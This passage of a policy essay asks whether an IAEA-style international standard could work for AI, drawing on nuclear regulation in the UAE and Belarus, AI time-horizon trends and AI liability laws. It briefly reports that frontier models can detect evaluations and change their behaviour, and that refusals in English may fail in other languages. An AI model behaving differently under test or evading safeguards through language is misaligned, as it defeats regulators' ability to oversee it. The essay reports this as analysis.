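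However, a shortage of expertise creates demand for a standard only where a government has something to regulate. When a country builds its first nuclear power plant, its regulator must decide whether to license it. Most countries without AI expertise have no developer of frontier models to license. Their ministries, banks and hospitals use models that foreign companies trained. These countries have less use for a standard on training models safely than for rules on buying AI systems, adapting them and reporting accidents.

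By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). Most of these systems do one narrow job, and the agency's reviewers can still judge how well they perform. A health ministry without such reviewers could gain a lot from an international text based on the agency's experience, much as a new nuclear regulator gains from an IAEA guide.

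Frontier AI models are harder to oversee. Rost argues that oversight depends on the overseer's ability to evaluate the system, and recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Even full access to a model's internal parameters and training records does not solve this problem. Rost compared six governance arrangements, from software used in criminal sentencing to the voluntary commitments of AI companies, and found that disclosure works less well as a remedy when the system is more capable. However, one person made all the ratings, and the arrangements for the most capable systems were also among the newest and weakest. Rost acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of new, weak governance. If capability does matter, a poor country's regulator would be short of a skill that rich countries have not fully acquired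 either.

### Whether an agency would know enough

When the IAEA asked governments in 1987 how they regulated nuclear power, the usable replies came from countries with about 98 per cent of the world's 417 operating reactors. Governments had the knowledge, and the agency could collect it with a questionnaire. An AI agency that sent governments a similar questionnaire today would learn much less, because developers are the ones who know how they trained their models, what their tests found before release and how customers misuse the products. A few government institutes have learned part of this through their own testing.

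Some independent organisations also evaluate AI systems. In October 2026, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Such work usually requires a company's cooperation. An international agency would need similar access, or staff on loan from organisations that have it, and companies and governments have reasons not to share either. For instance, a detailed test of whether an AI system can help build a biological weapon could be useful to someone who wanted to build one.

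An agency can be useful to the governments that most need help even if it knows no more than the leading developers, as long as it knows more than the regulators that adopt its text. For a ministry with two or three AI specialists, a careful summary of what the best institutes already do would be new and valuable. Similarly, established regulators learned little from the IAEA codes, but states that were still building their systems used the codes extensively.

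The UAE's experience suggests that an agency might help even more by passing on evaluations. Grant thought that countries can readily reuse each other's assessments of a reactor's design, but must assess each site afresh. AI evaluations could be even easier to reuse, because a company usually offers the same model in many countries, whereas each reactor is built separately. Language and local use would still need to be assessed in each country, as a reactor's site does. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and a test from abroad would miss this.

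There are early signs of governments sharing tests. In 2025, members of the network of institutes, including Kenya, ran a common set of tests on AI agents in several languages, including Kiswahili. A government that could not have designed the exercise alone could take part and learn the method. This is a fairly clear case of borrowed expertise, although it concerns how to test a model and created no binding rules.

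Similarity between laws is weaker evidence that a state is borrowing expertise. South Korea's framework law on AI, in force since January 2026, resembles the European Union's AI Act. Both place heavier duties on risky uses and on models whose training exceeded a set amount of computing. But South Korea has its own AI developers and safety institute, so a shortage of specialists is an unlikely explanation. Korean companies that sell in Europe face the European rules anyway, so the government has a commercial reason to keep its own law similar.

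### Whether an AI standard could stay current

Nuclear technology changes slowly enough for IAEA standards to keep up, even though the agency works slowly. Türkiye agreed to buy a Russian reactor design in 2010 and began building it in 2018. An IAEA standard that took several years to write would still have described the plant when the standard was published. The agency can also work faster when it has to. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, government experts revised the codes within about a year, according to Blix's letter, which the IAEA reproduced.

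AI advances a lot even in a year. METR usually measures models by their time horizon, a metric that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task typically takes people. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025, compared with up to 27 hours in the November 2026 report, which used a new and harder set of tasks.

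A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase every year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, had estimated the same rate, up from about threefold a year before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure did not yet show a slowdown.

IAEA member states have 120 days to comment on a draft, which is longer than one doubling of the time horizon. If the trend continued, a time horizon of 27 hours would reach about 58 hours by the end of the comment period and about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the end of a one-year revision. Over a four-year drafting process it would grow about ten-thousandfold, to more than a century of full-time work. That last figure is not a sensible forecast, but it shows that the drafters would have no reliable idea of the systems their text would govern.

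Some parts of a standard would age more slowly than this. Time horizons measure ability, mostly at software tasks, and a duty to report accidents does not become obsolete when models get better at those tasks. The vulnerable parts are those that assume models can or cannot do certain things. A pass mark on a test becomes meaningless once every new model exceeds it, and a threshold based on computing power becomes less precise as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

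Defenders of an international standard can therefore reply that it should regulate the process and leave out the numbers. It could require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, decide in advance what result would stop the release, and let outsiders check the work. Nuclear regulation offers some support. The principle that a regulator should not promote the industry has outlasted several editions of the standards, and the UAE wrote its regulations to suit any modern reactor. Rost notes that in medicine, the US regulator can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to an AI device, so the rule covers versions that do not yet exist.

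The reply that process standards last is convincing, but it weakens the case for borrowed expertise. These standards last because they are general, while the detailed guidance that would help an inexperienced regulator most would go out of date first. Bangladesh could adopt general requirements even though it lacked the people to apply them. Similarly, a regulator that orders a developer to test for dangerous abilities must still judge whether the tests were any good. This becomes harder if models recognise tests, or if, as METR reports, their abilities are getting harder to measure.

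An agency could partly avoid this problem by splitting its standards, as the IAEA does, into stable requirements that governments approve and guides that its own staff revise, perhaps every few months. States that adopt the standards would then need a way to keep up, because a law that names a particular edition would be out of date almost immediately. Where Pakistan has no regulation of its own, its regulator can apply the latest US rules or IAEA standards. Legislatures may reasonably dislike this approach for AI, since it lets officials abroad change domestic rules without a vote. A small regulator would also have to master new guidance several times a year.

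The agency may more realistically run the tests itself and share the results with governments that have very few specialists. Those governments would then have findings about the model in use, as the UAE had Korean findings about its reactor, and would need only enough expertise to check how far the findings applied at home.

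## Legitimacy with neighbours, partners and the public

A government that adopts an international standard can tell a worried neighbour or a hesitant supplier that its rules came from outside and that other states helped to write them. This gives the government legitimacy only if the neighbour or supplier already respects the body that issued the standard.

Legitimacy here means that an audience accepts a decision as proper by its own values. Juozaitis (2020) used roughly this definition in *Lietuvos opozicijos Astravo atominei elektrinei (de)legitimacija per Tarptautinę atominės energijos agentūrą* to study a dispute over a nuclear plant in Belarus. Legitimacy is separate from safety, since people can accept a dangerous plant or reject a safe one.

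### The UAE's promises to its future suppliers

When the United Arab Emirates sought nuclear reactors, it had reason to expect suspicion. The Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had sent most of the equipment for his illicit nuclear network through Dubai's free-trade zones, and Iranian front companies were re-exporting banned goods from the same zones. In 2006 an uproar in the US Congress had pushed a state-owned Dubai company into selling its American port operations. Stein, in *U.S. – UAE Nuclear Cooperation* (2009), describes the UAE's April 2008 policy paper as an attempt to reassure a sceptical international community.

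UAE officials spent six months on the country's nuclear white paper. They consulted the IAEA and eight governments, including those of France, the United States, Russia and South Korea, according to MEED's *UAE unveils nuclear white paper* (2008), so several possible suppliers had a say in it. Emirates 24/7's *Nuclear white paper released* reports the foreign minister as saying that the paper was meant to introduce the programme to the international community and to the domestic bodies that would carry it out.

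The IAEA's country profile *United Arab Emirates* (2022) lists the paper's six commitments. The UAE promised complete transparency and the highest standards of non-proliferation, safety and security. It said it would work directly with the IAEA and "conform to its standards", choose responsible nations as partners, and plan for the long term. It also gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, either of which can yield material for weapons.

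The UAE and the United States signed a memorandum on nuclear cooperation one day after the launch, as the UAE Embassy announced in *United Arab Emirates-US Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation in Peaceful Uses* (2008). A full agreement took effect in December 2009, and ten days later the UAE chose a Korean-led group to build four reactors. The Korean design used American technology, so the agreement also mattered for that sale.

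The UAE's promise to follow IAEA safety standards probably contributed little to American support for its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, supported the agreement because its non-proliferation conditions went beyond what treaties and American law required. The UAE's decision to forgo enrichment and reprocessing eased the worries of many observers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* (2010). Opponents mostly raised the UAE's trade with Iran, its weak export controls and its human rights record. Some members of Congress mentioned safety, but the debate was mainly about weapons.

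Guzman's model of reputation fits the UAE's case well. Giving up uranium enrichment was a larger sacrifice than others expected of the UAE, and Jordan was refusing to make it at the time. Suppliers would have expected any serious newcomer to follow IAEA safety standards, so promising to follow them earned the UAE little credit, although omitting that promise might have alarmed suppliers.

Even the non-proliferation pledge was not necessary for every partner. In January 2008, three months before the paper appeared, France signed a cooperation agreement with the UAE that contains no specific limits on enrichment. French officials may have known the pledge was coming, since the UAE was consulting them on the draft. Energy for Growth Hub's *The UAE is a successful non proliferation model for nuclear newcomers* (2025) attributes the country's access to technology to non-proliferation commitments,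 openness and independent regulation together, though a single case is not enough to separate their effects.

Qatar, a neighbour, was harder to persuade than the suppliers. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, it wrote to the IAEA in 2019 that the UAE's Barakah plant threatened the region's stability and environment, and that a radioactive plume could reach Doha in five to thirteen hours. The UAE's representative to the agency replied that the claims were false and that his country was committed to the highest safety standards, as Duncan reported in *UAE rejects Qatar's claims to IAEA about Barakah station*. The UAE and three other Arab states had cut ties with Qatar in 2017, so it is hard to tell how much of the complaint came from concern about the plant.

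The quarrel between Qatar and the UAE ended in 2021. After the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant was attacked in 2026, a Qatari ambassador condemned the attack, called the UAE's security inseparable from that of the Gulf states, and praised the IAEA's response, according to the Qatari Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar Reiterates Condemnation of Attack on UAE's Barakah Nuclear Power Plant* (2026). Because the UAE had cited the same standards throughout, better relations between the two governments are the more likely reason for the change of tone.

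### Belarus, Lithuania and the Astravets plant

Belarus built its first nuclear plant at Astravets (Ostrovets in Russian), about 40 kilometres from the Vilnius region, where Lithuania's capital lies. A Russian state company supplied the reactors. Lithuania has opposed the plant partly on safety grounds and partly to keep Russian influence out of the region's energy supply.

Lithuanian leaders presented the IAEA as an impartial authority. They demanded that Belarus follow the agency's standards and invite its review missions, and accused Belarus of ignoring or violating the standards. Belarus had invited nine missions by early 2021 and cited their conclusions in reply.

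Juozaitis examined what the IAEA published about the Belarusian programme between 2007 and 2020. The agency's heads mentioned Belarus in 21 statements during the project, praising it in seven and never criticising it. On a visit in 2016, Yukiya Amano, then Director General, called Belarus the most advanced nuclear newcomer. In its press releases, the IAEA treated the invitation of a mission as evidence in itself that Belarus cared about safety.

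The mission reports contained criticism, but their summaries phrased it as advice. The 2010 review of emergency planning, for example, concluded that Belarus had a reliable system that needed updating for the new plant. Juozaitis took this to mean that the system did not yet meet the standards. Each mission also assessed only one part of the programme, such as emergency planning or the site, so no single report gave an overall assessment of the plant.

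Juozaitis, who works at Lithuania's military academy, read only the summaries, introductions and conclusions of the mission reports, reasoning that ordinary readers would not look further. This is a reasonable way to study public messages, but it does not show what readers came to believe. There are some signs of influence, as writers in *The National Interest* and *Forbes*, among others, drew on IAEA publications to defend the plant's safety or question Lithuania's complaints.

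The IAEA has its own interest in a newcomer's success, which reflects well on it and serves its statutory mandate to encourage the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Its summary of its work with Belarus lists the country's nuclear plant under project successes. Because the agency both promotes nuclear energy and judges its safety, it will find it easier to praise a new programme than to condemn one.

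Lithuania was not persuaded. Its parliament passed a law in 2017 declaring the Belarusian nuclear plant in Ostrovets unsafe, and its grid operator halted electricity trade with Belarus in November 2020, when the first reactor began producing power. Belarus's foreign minister called the objections economically motivated, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In March 2026 Lithuania told other EU governments that the plant was still an unacceptable risk and that Belarus had left many technical questions unanswered (*Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets*, circulated by the Council of the European Union, 2026).

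The IAEA's praise may have given Belarus some legitimacy with people who had no stake in its dispute with Lithuania. Belarus had a Russian design and Russian finance, so it could probably have built the nuclear plant without the praise, but the praise gave it an answer to critics. Lithuania had made that answer more effective by insisting that IAEA experts were the right people to judge. Although the two governments disagreed about almost everything else, both accepted that the IAEA's standards applied.

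### Who sits on the drafting committees

Governments accept the IAEA as a reference point partly because they can take part in writing its standards. According to Tonhauser, the agency's leadership at first chose a limited number of committee members strictly for their technical competence, but later invited all member states to nominate members "in order to promote broader adherence to the safety standards".

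States took up the offer unevenly. By 2009 the transport committee had more than 120 members, while the others had about 35 each. Nearly every country ships or receives radioactive material, but few run reactors. Adoption is also widest in transport, but this doesn't establish that a committee seat leads to adoption, as the IAEA reasoned. Aviation and shipping rules make the transport regulations binding, and a country with material to ship has reason both to join the committee and to adopt the rules.

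The right to nominate committee members is also less useful to a poor country, because the committees work only in English and governments or organisations pay their own members' costs. Under the IAEA's terms of reference for the committees, a state may instead name a "corresponding member", who receives the drafts and can comment in writing but does not generally attend meetings. A small regulator can stay informed this way, but it misses the conversations in which drafters settle the wording.

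The IAEA committees where experts write and review the safety standards have broad membership, but the Commission on Safety Standards, which oversees them, is a small expert body. In 2009 it still had 28 members, chosen for their technical competence. Newcomers can also move from reading the standards to writing them. The UAE, for example, now takes part in all five committees.

Wide consultation takes time. According to the Russian nuclear regulator, Rostechnadzor, the Commission has supported proposals to replace two rounds of document review with one and to cut review periods from 120 days to 60. A regulator with a large staff can meet the shorter deadline, but one as small as Bangladesh's may often have to let a draft pass without comment.

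### What consensus costs

The committees adopt standards by consensus, so a determined minority can delay a strict requirement. In the invented example below, five states are negotiating how many hours a plant must be able to withstand a loss of outside electricity. Each state has a current rule and a limit it would refuse to exceed.

| State | Current rule | Strictest rule it would accept | Result of an 8-hour standard | Result of a 24-hour standard |
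|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 hours | 72 hours | No change | No change |
| B | 48 hours | 48 hours | No change | No change |
| C | 12 hours | 24 hours | No change | Rises to 24 |
| D | 12 hours | 24 hours | No change | Rises to 24 |
| E | 4 hours | 8 hours | Rises to 8 | Refuses, stays at 4 |

Under consensus, the states adopt the 8-hour standard. All five can say they meet it, but only E has changed anything, and the total gain is 4 hours. A majority able to overrule E could set the standard at 24 hours. Four states would then meet it, for a total gain of 24 hours, but E would ignore the standard, as it is free to do.

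The stricter standard is not obviously better. E has the weakest rule, so its extra four hours might prevent more accidents than the extra twelve in C and D. The main benefit of consensus is that E would have a hard time disowning a text it had agreed to, whereas it could tell its neighbours that the 24-hour standard was other countries' idea.

Real negotiators can get around a deadlock in ways the example leaves out. They can write a general requirement and put the figure in a Safety Guide, or use "should" where some states would reject "shall". They can also give up legal force. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require existing plants to move towards the safety objectives for new ones. The parties could not reach consensus on this, and in 2015 they adopted a non-binding declaration with similar aims instead. They were negotiating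 a treaty, but they faced the same choice between strictness and agreement as a drafting committee.

After Fukushima, Lithuania supported proposals to make the IAEA's safety standards and review missions compulsory and to publish the missions' results, largely because the rules would then have applied to the Astravets nuclear plant in neighbouring Belarus. The standards are still voluntary. Binding standards might have given Lithuania a stronger case, but fewer governments would have agreed to them.

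### Who would need reassurance about AI

Voters are the most obvious audience for an AI standard, and many are worried about AI. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center polled adults in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned ranged from 16 per cent in South Korea to about half in countries such as the United States and Italy.

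Whether public concern gives a government a reason to look abroad for rules also depends on whether people trust it to write its own. In the same poll, 89 per cent of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22 per cent of Greeks. A Greek minister would probably gain more than an Indian one from being able to say that a rule had international backing. This is an inference, because Pew did not ask about standards from an international agency.

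The nuclear cases are weak evidence of how voters react, since neither the UAE nor Belarus holds competitive national elections. Most voters will never read a safety standard, but they might hear that their government follows one. Whether this reassures them may depend on what happens next. A serious accident with a model that met the standard would damage trust in both the government and the agency.

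Trading partners more closely resemble the audience the UAE faced in 2008, and the UAE is again an example. It wants advanced American AI chips, but the US government controls their export and wants to be sure that they do not reach China. When Microsoft invested in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, the deal included security assurances to the US and UAE governments. A standard on testing models for dangerous abilities would not have addressed that concern, just as IAEA safety standards did not address Congress's questions about Iran. Such a standard would help more with a partner whose hospitals or banks will use the exporting country's AI systems.

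Rival states are the hardest to convince. American officials would learn little from a Chinese promise to follow an international standard on training frontier models unless they could check it, and vice versa. The two governments have at least some contact. President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 helped put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), which gives a Chinese view of the meeting. A shared standard could give officials on both sides common definitions, even if it did not make them trust each other.

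### Whether one body could be credible to everyone

Governments are pursuing AI cooperation through separate channels. Premier Li Qiang has proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, Gizmodo reported in *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China*. The United States prefers to work through private enterprise and alliances among democracies, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the split as growing. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a dialogue among governments.

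An organisation can lend legitimacy only to people who see it as legitimate. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53 per cent of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. A government might lose credibility at home if it adopted a text from a body that voters saw as American or Chinese. Its choice of forum could also look like taking sides. Just Security notes that China presents itself as a champion of multilateralism in direct opposition to American export controls.

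Rival states can belong to the same body. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA at its foundation in 1957, during the Cold War, so neither could dismiss it as the other's creation. Both also wanted to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons, which gave them a reason beyond reactor safety to support the agency. The United States and China might have a comparable interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists. According to Just Security, their AI policies are also converging in some areas, despite the rhetoric.

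Governments that cannot agree on an organisation might still agree on a text. Other intergovernmental organisations co-sponsor some IAEA safety standards, so one document carries several names. Rival AI forums could co-sponsor a standard in the same way, and a government could then cite whichever sponsor its audience respected. However, every additional sponsor would have to approve the wording, and a text that the US, China and the UN could all accept would probably recommend little that leading developers were not already doing. It might still be useful to a country with no AI rules.

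### Announcements and practice

States that want to look responsible gain more from announcing standards than from following them, which can lead to mock compliance. The UAE got its nuclear memorandum with the United States a day after publishing its nuclear policy, more than a year before it had a nuclear law or a regulator to enforce one. It adopted a stronger export control law in 2007 but had issued no implementing regulations by mid-2010, according to the Congressional Research Service. The nuclear agreement took effect even though some members of Congress had wanted proof of better controls first.

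The UAE followed through on much of its nuclear policy. It wrote the ban on enrichment and reprocessing into its 2009 law and its agreement with the United States. An advisory board of foreign experts, chaired by the former IAEA head Hans Blix, published 16 reports on the programme between 2010 and 2017. The government had more reason to keep going than a state that gets everything it wants on the first day, because it still needed its partners for years after the announcement and they could have withdrawn.

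Defenders of public commitments reply that such commitments give critics something to hold a government to. Lithuania, for example, argued in a letter to the IAEA that Belarus had not fully carried out recommendations from the agency's missions in 2012, 2016 and 2018, and named gaps in nuclear regulation and emergency planning, according to Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Lithuania calls on International Atomic Energy Agency to take action*. Lithuania could be this specific because Belarus had invited the missions and the IAEA had published most of their reports.

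But Belarus also decided what the reviewers looked at. Lithuania objected mainly to the site. In *Fundamental problems of the Astravets Nuclear Power Plant under construction in Belarus*, the ministry argued that Belarus had chosen the site in 2008, before it began the cross-border environmental assessment that a UN treaty requires. An IAEA mission examined the site in 2017, but according to Lithuania, Belarus restricted the mission's scope and the team did not assess the criteria for choosing the location. The letter to the agency gave Lithuania a better argument but did not stop the plant.

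Commitments help critics, but they change a government's behaviour only if those critics have some power over that government. The US Congress had such power over the UAE, but Lithuania had very little over Belarus. For AI, voters, courts or large customers might have this power in some countries, while in others there may be nobody who does.

An agency could help the critics by writing requirements that outsiders can check. If a standard required governments to ensure "adequate testing" of frontier models, almost any government could claim to comply. If it required them to make developers publish a test report before each release, a journalist could find out within a day whether a report existed, though not whether the tests were sound.

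## A defence in court and in trade disputes

Lithuania's letter to the IAEA did not stop the Astravets plant, but a court can order a government or company to halt a project or pay for the harm it causes. Defendants in such cases often need to show that they took proper care. Following an international standard helps them do this because experts from many countries agreed on it before the dispute began.

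How much a non-binding standard helps as a defence depends on who the defendant is. A state may have to defend itself against another state before an international tribunal, a regulator may have to defend a licence in its own country's courts, and a company may face claims from people it has harmed.

### States before international tribunals

International law requires states to exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable care that activities under their control do not cause harm beyond their borders. A state that takes this care does not break the rule if an accident happens anyway. The rule does not specify what reasonable care involves at a reactor or a paper mill, so judges turn to more detailed texts, including non-binding ones.

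In the *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina sued Uruguay at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, over a pulp mill on the river that forms their border. In its 2010 judgment, the court considered two texts that were not binding on either country: UN guidelines from 1987 on environmental impact assessment and a European Union document on the best available techniques for making pulp and paper. However, the countries' 1975 treaty on the river required them to act in keeping with the guidelines of international technical bodies, so Uruguay had to take the UN text into account.

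The UN guidelines were too general to settle much. They called for as much detail as the likely effects deserved, and the court left the rest to Uruguay's own law. The European document was more useful to Uruguay because it covered specifics such as pollutant discharge per tonne of pulp. The court found no evidence that the mill fell short of it.

Uruguay still lost part of the case, because it had authorised the mill without first notifying Argentina as the treaty required. In 2019 the parties to the UN treaty on cross-border environmental assessment similarly found that Belarus had broken it, partly by failing to explain properly why it had chosen the Astravets site. Belarus could not answer that complaint by citing praise from IAEA missions.

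In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ also held that due diligence requires "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing rules as well as adopting them, so a state that adopts a standard without enforcing it has a poor defence.

A 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining came closer to offering states a safe harbour, a legal rule that fully or partly protects those who followed a named standard. Companies that mine the international seabed need a state to sponsor them. Nauru, a small Pacific island country, wanted to sponsor one but feared that an accident could cost more than it could pay. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a sponsor is not liable for its contractor's failures if it has adopted laws and taken administrative measures reasonably appropriate for making the contractor comply. The chamber generally expected the same of rich and poor sponsors,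 since companies might otherwise move to the countries with the weakest rules.

The chamber added that the care required can change with scientific knowledge and should be greater for riskier activities. By this reasoning, a state that copied a safety standard in 1996 and never updated it would have a weaker defence each year. But the international rules on seabed mining are binding, so a nuclear regulator cannot assume that IAEA standards would protect it in the same way.

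In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ confirmed that non-binding norms can help define due diligence. Its examples included decisions by conferences of treaty members and recommended technical practices. The court also said the care expected of a state depends partly on its capabilities. The opinion is not binding and concerns the climate, but it rests on a general duty to prevent significant environmental harm, which could also apply to a reactor accident.

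No international tribunal has used this reasoning to judge a reactor accident. The 1986 Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across Europe, but no state brought a claim against the Soviet Union. If a state sued over a similar accident today, judges would probably consult the IAEA standards, since the preamble to the Convention on Nuclear Safety mentions internationally formulated safety guidelines as a source of guidance. But nobody has brought such a lawsuit in four decades, so the prospect of one is unlikely to be a ministry's main reason for adopting hundreds of pages of rules.

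A tribunal could also hold a standard against a state that never adopted it. This risk gives a cautious government a reason to adopt the standard, but it also gives governments a reason to resist strict wording during drafting.

### Presumptions in trade law

The benefit is more definite in trade law. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health. Under Article 3.2, a national measure that conforms to international standards counts as necessary to protect health, and WTO panels presume that it is consistent with the agreement. If a country adopts the international limit for pesticide residues on imported fruit, an exporting country that complains has to overcome this presumption. A country that sets a stricter limit needs a scientific justification.

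In a 1998 dispute over a European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a measure conforms to an international standard, and so gets the presumption, only if it embodies the standard completely. A measure merely based on a standard does not get the presumption, although the complaining country must still make a case against it.

A state can also win without the presumption. After the Fukushima accident, South Korea banned fish from eight Japanese prefectures and demanded extra radiation tests on other Japanese food, going beyond the international guideline levels. Japan took the dispute to the WTO in 2015 and won before a panel in 2018, but the Appellate Body reversed the main findings a year later. South Korea kept its ban, but a country that applied the international levels would probably have avoided the four years of litigation.

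The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers most other rules on products. Under Article 2.5, panels presume that a regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows a relevant international standard and serves a listed aim, such as safety or national security. The complaining country can rebut this presumption. The presumption does not excuse discrimination between trading partners.

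The standard must also come from an international standardising organisation that is open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. The Appellate Body held this in a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, and therefore did not accept a text from an organisation that new countries could join only by invitation.

WTO rules are now harder to enforce, which makes the presumptions less useful. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, so it has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal and leave the dispute unresolved, unless both sides have agreed on another way to hear appeals. The presumptions also matter less for reactors than for food, because a country buying a reactor is rarely accused of blocking reactor imports.

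### Regulators in their own courts

In its Kudankulam judgment of May 2013, the Supreme Court of India considered a challenge to a nuclear plant on the coast of Tamil Nadu, where two Russian-designed reactors were nearly ready to start. The Fukushima accident had strengthened local opposition, and an official task force had since recommended 17 further safety measures for the plant. The activist G. Sundarrajan argued that the plant should not start until all of them were in place.

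The judges could not assess a reactor themselves. They discussed the IAEA's safety principles and the Indian regulator's own codes at length and accepted the official experts' view that the plant was safe. They let the project go ahead subject to 15 directions, one of which required a report on compliance before the plant started. The first reactor achieved a sustained chain reaction that July.

International standards helped the Indian government show that it had not invented its own test of safety, but they may not have decided the case. The judges also held that nuclear policy was a matter for the government, and they gave weight to the country's need for electricity. They might have reached the same result on national codes alone. India also did not fully follow the IAEA's standards. The national auditor had reported in 2012 that the regulator was legally subordinate to the government,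 whereas the IAEA requires a regulator to be effectively independent.

This motive should be strongest where courts are willing to overrule the government. A regulator in India, Germany or the United States has to expect lawsuits from opponents of a plant, and an international standard helps it explain its decisions to judges who are not engineers. Opponents can also use the standard to point out what the regulator failed to do. In Belarus, where courts rarely rule against the government, a regulator has little reason to prepare for such lawsuits.

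### Why nuclear operators gain little

A standard is much less useful as a defence for the company that runs a reactor. In states that have joined the Paris Convention of 1960 or the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator must pay for damage from a nuclear accident even if it did nothing wrong, except in a few cases such as war. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness, so the operator owes them the same amount whether or not it followed IAEA guides, up to any limit in national law.

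The conventions also direct all claims to the operator, so victims generally cannot sue the company that designed or built the reactor. Suppliers therefore have little need for this defence either. Operators must hold insurance or other financial security, and an insurer may ask about standards even if a court would not.

Following a standard can help a defendant in a negligence case, where the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, nearby residents sued for harm to their health. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that federal radiation limits defined the care owed to them, so they had to show that the plant had exceeded those limits.

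Courts do not always accept such a defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for coal barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Following a standard is usually evidence of care in a negligence case, but it does not settle the matter unless a statute gives it that effect.

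### What AI laws offer companies

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in recruitment and medicine. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard, a European standard that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the Act. Companies may comply in another way, but they then have to prove it without the presumption.

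By October 2026, only one standard, EN 18286, had earned the presumption of conformity. The presumption has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard sets requirements for a provider's quality management system and applies to every sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

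The EU also postponed the duties themselves, partly because the standards were late. The law that did so, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, was signed on 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal of the European Union. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those for AI built into certain regulated products start in August 2028.

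Developers of frontier models cannot yet benefit from the presumption. The Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, but European Parliament Research notes that following the code does not bring the presumption.

The presumption also does not protect a company from claims for damages. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Like a nuclear operator, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that it took care, though the claimant must still show that the product was defective. Safety requirements can influence whether a product is judged defective, so following a standard may give the manufacturer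 some indirect help.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, instead presumes that a company used reasonable care, whether or not it followed a standard. The act also protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The act names a profile for generative AI published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and accepts "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework.

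The Texas safe harbour is narrow. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation before facing a lawsuit. Several prohibitions apply only to intentional conduct, such as building an AI system to discriminate unlawfully. Penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus up to $40,000 for each day a violation continues. These sums alone give a large developer little reason to change how it tests its models.

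Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. A company would have had a defence if it both found and corrected a violation and followed NIST's AI risk framework, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on managing AI, or a comparable recognised framework. The state repealed these provisions before they took effect. The new law, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces the defence with a 60-day period for correcting violations, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The period is guaranteed only until 2030, and only for violations that can be corrected, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

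*Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, explains that the new Colorado law also removed the duty of reasonable care. Companies therefore lost the defence, but they also needed it much less because they had less liability to protect against.

Ohio offers a stronger precedent in a related field, cybersecurity. Since 2018, a business that suffers a data breach there has been able to defend itself against some damages claims by showing that its cybersecurity programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. These frameworks include ISO's information security standards and NIST documents.

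### Whether an agency's standard could qualify

Even an excellent standard from an international AI agency could have no legal effect in the places where companies most want protection. The table compares the laws described above.

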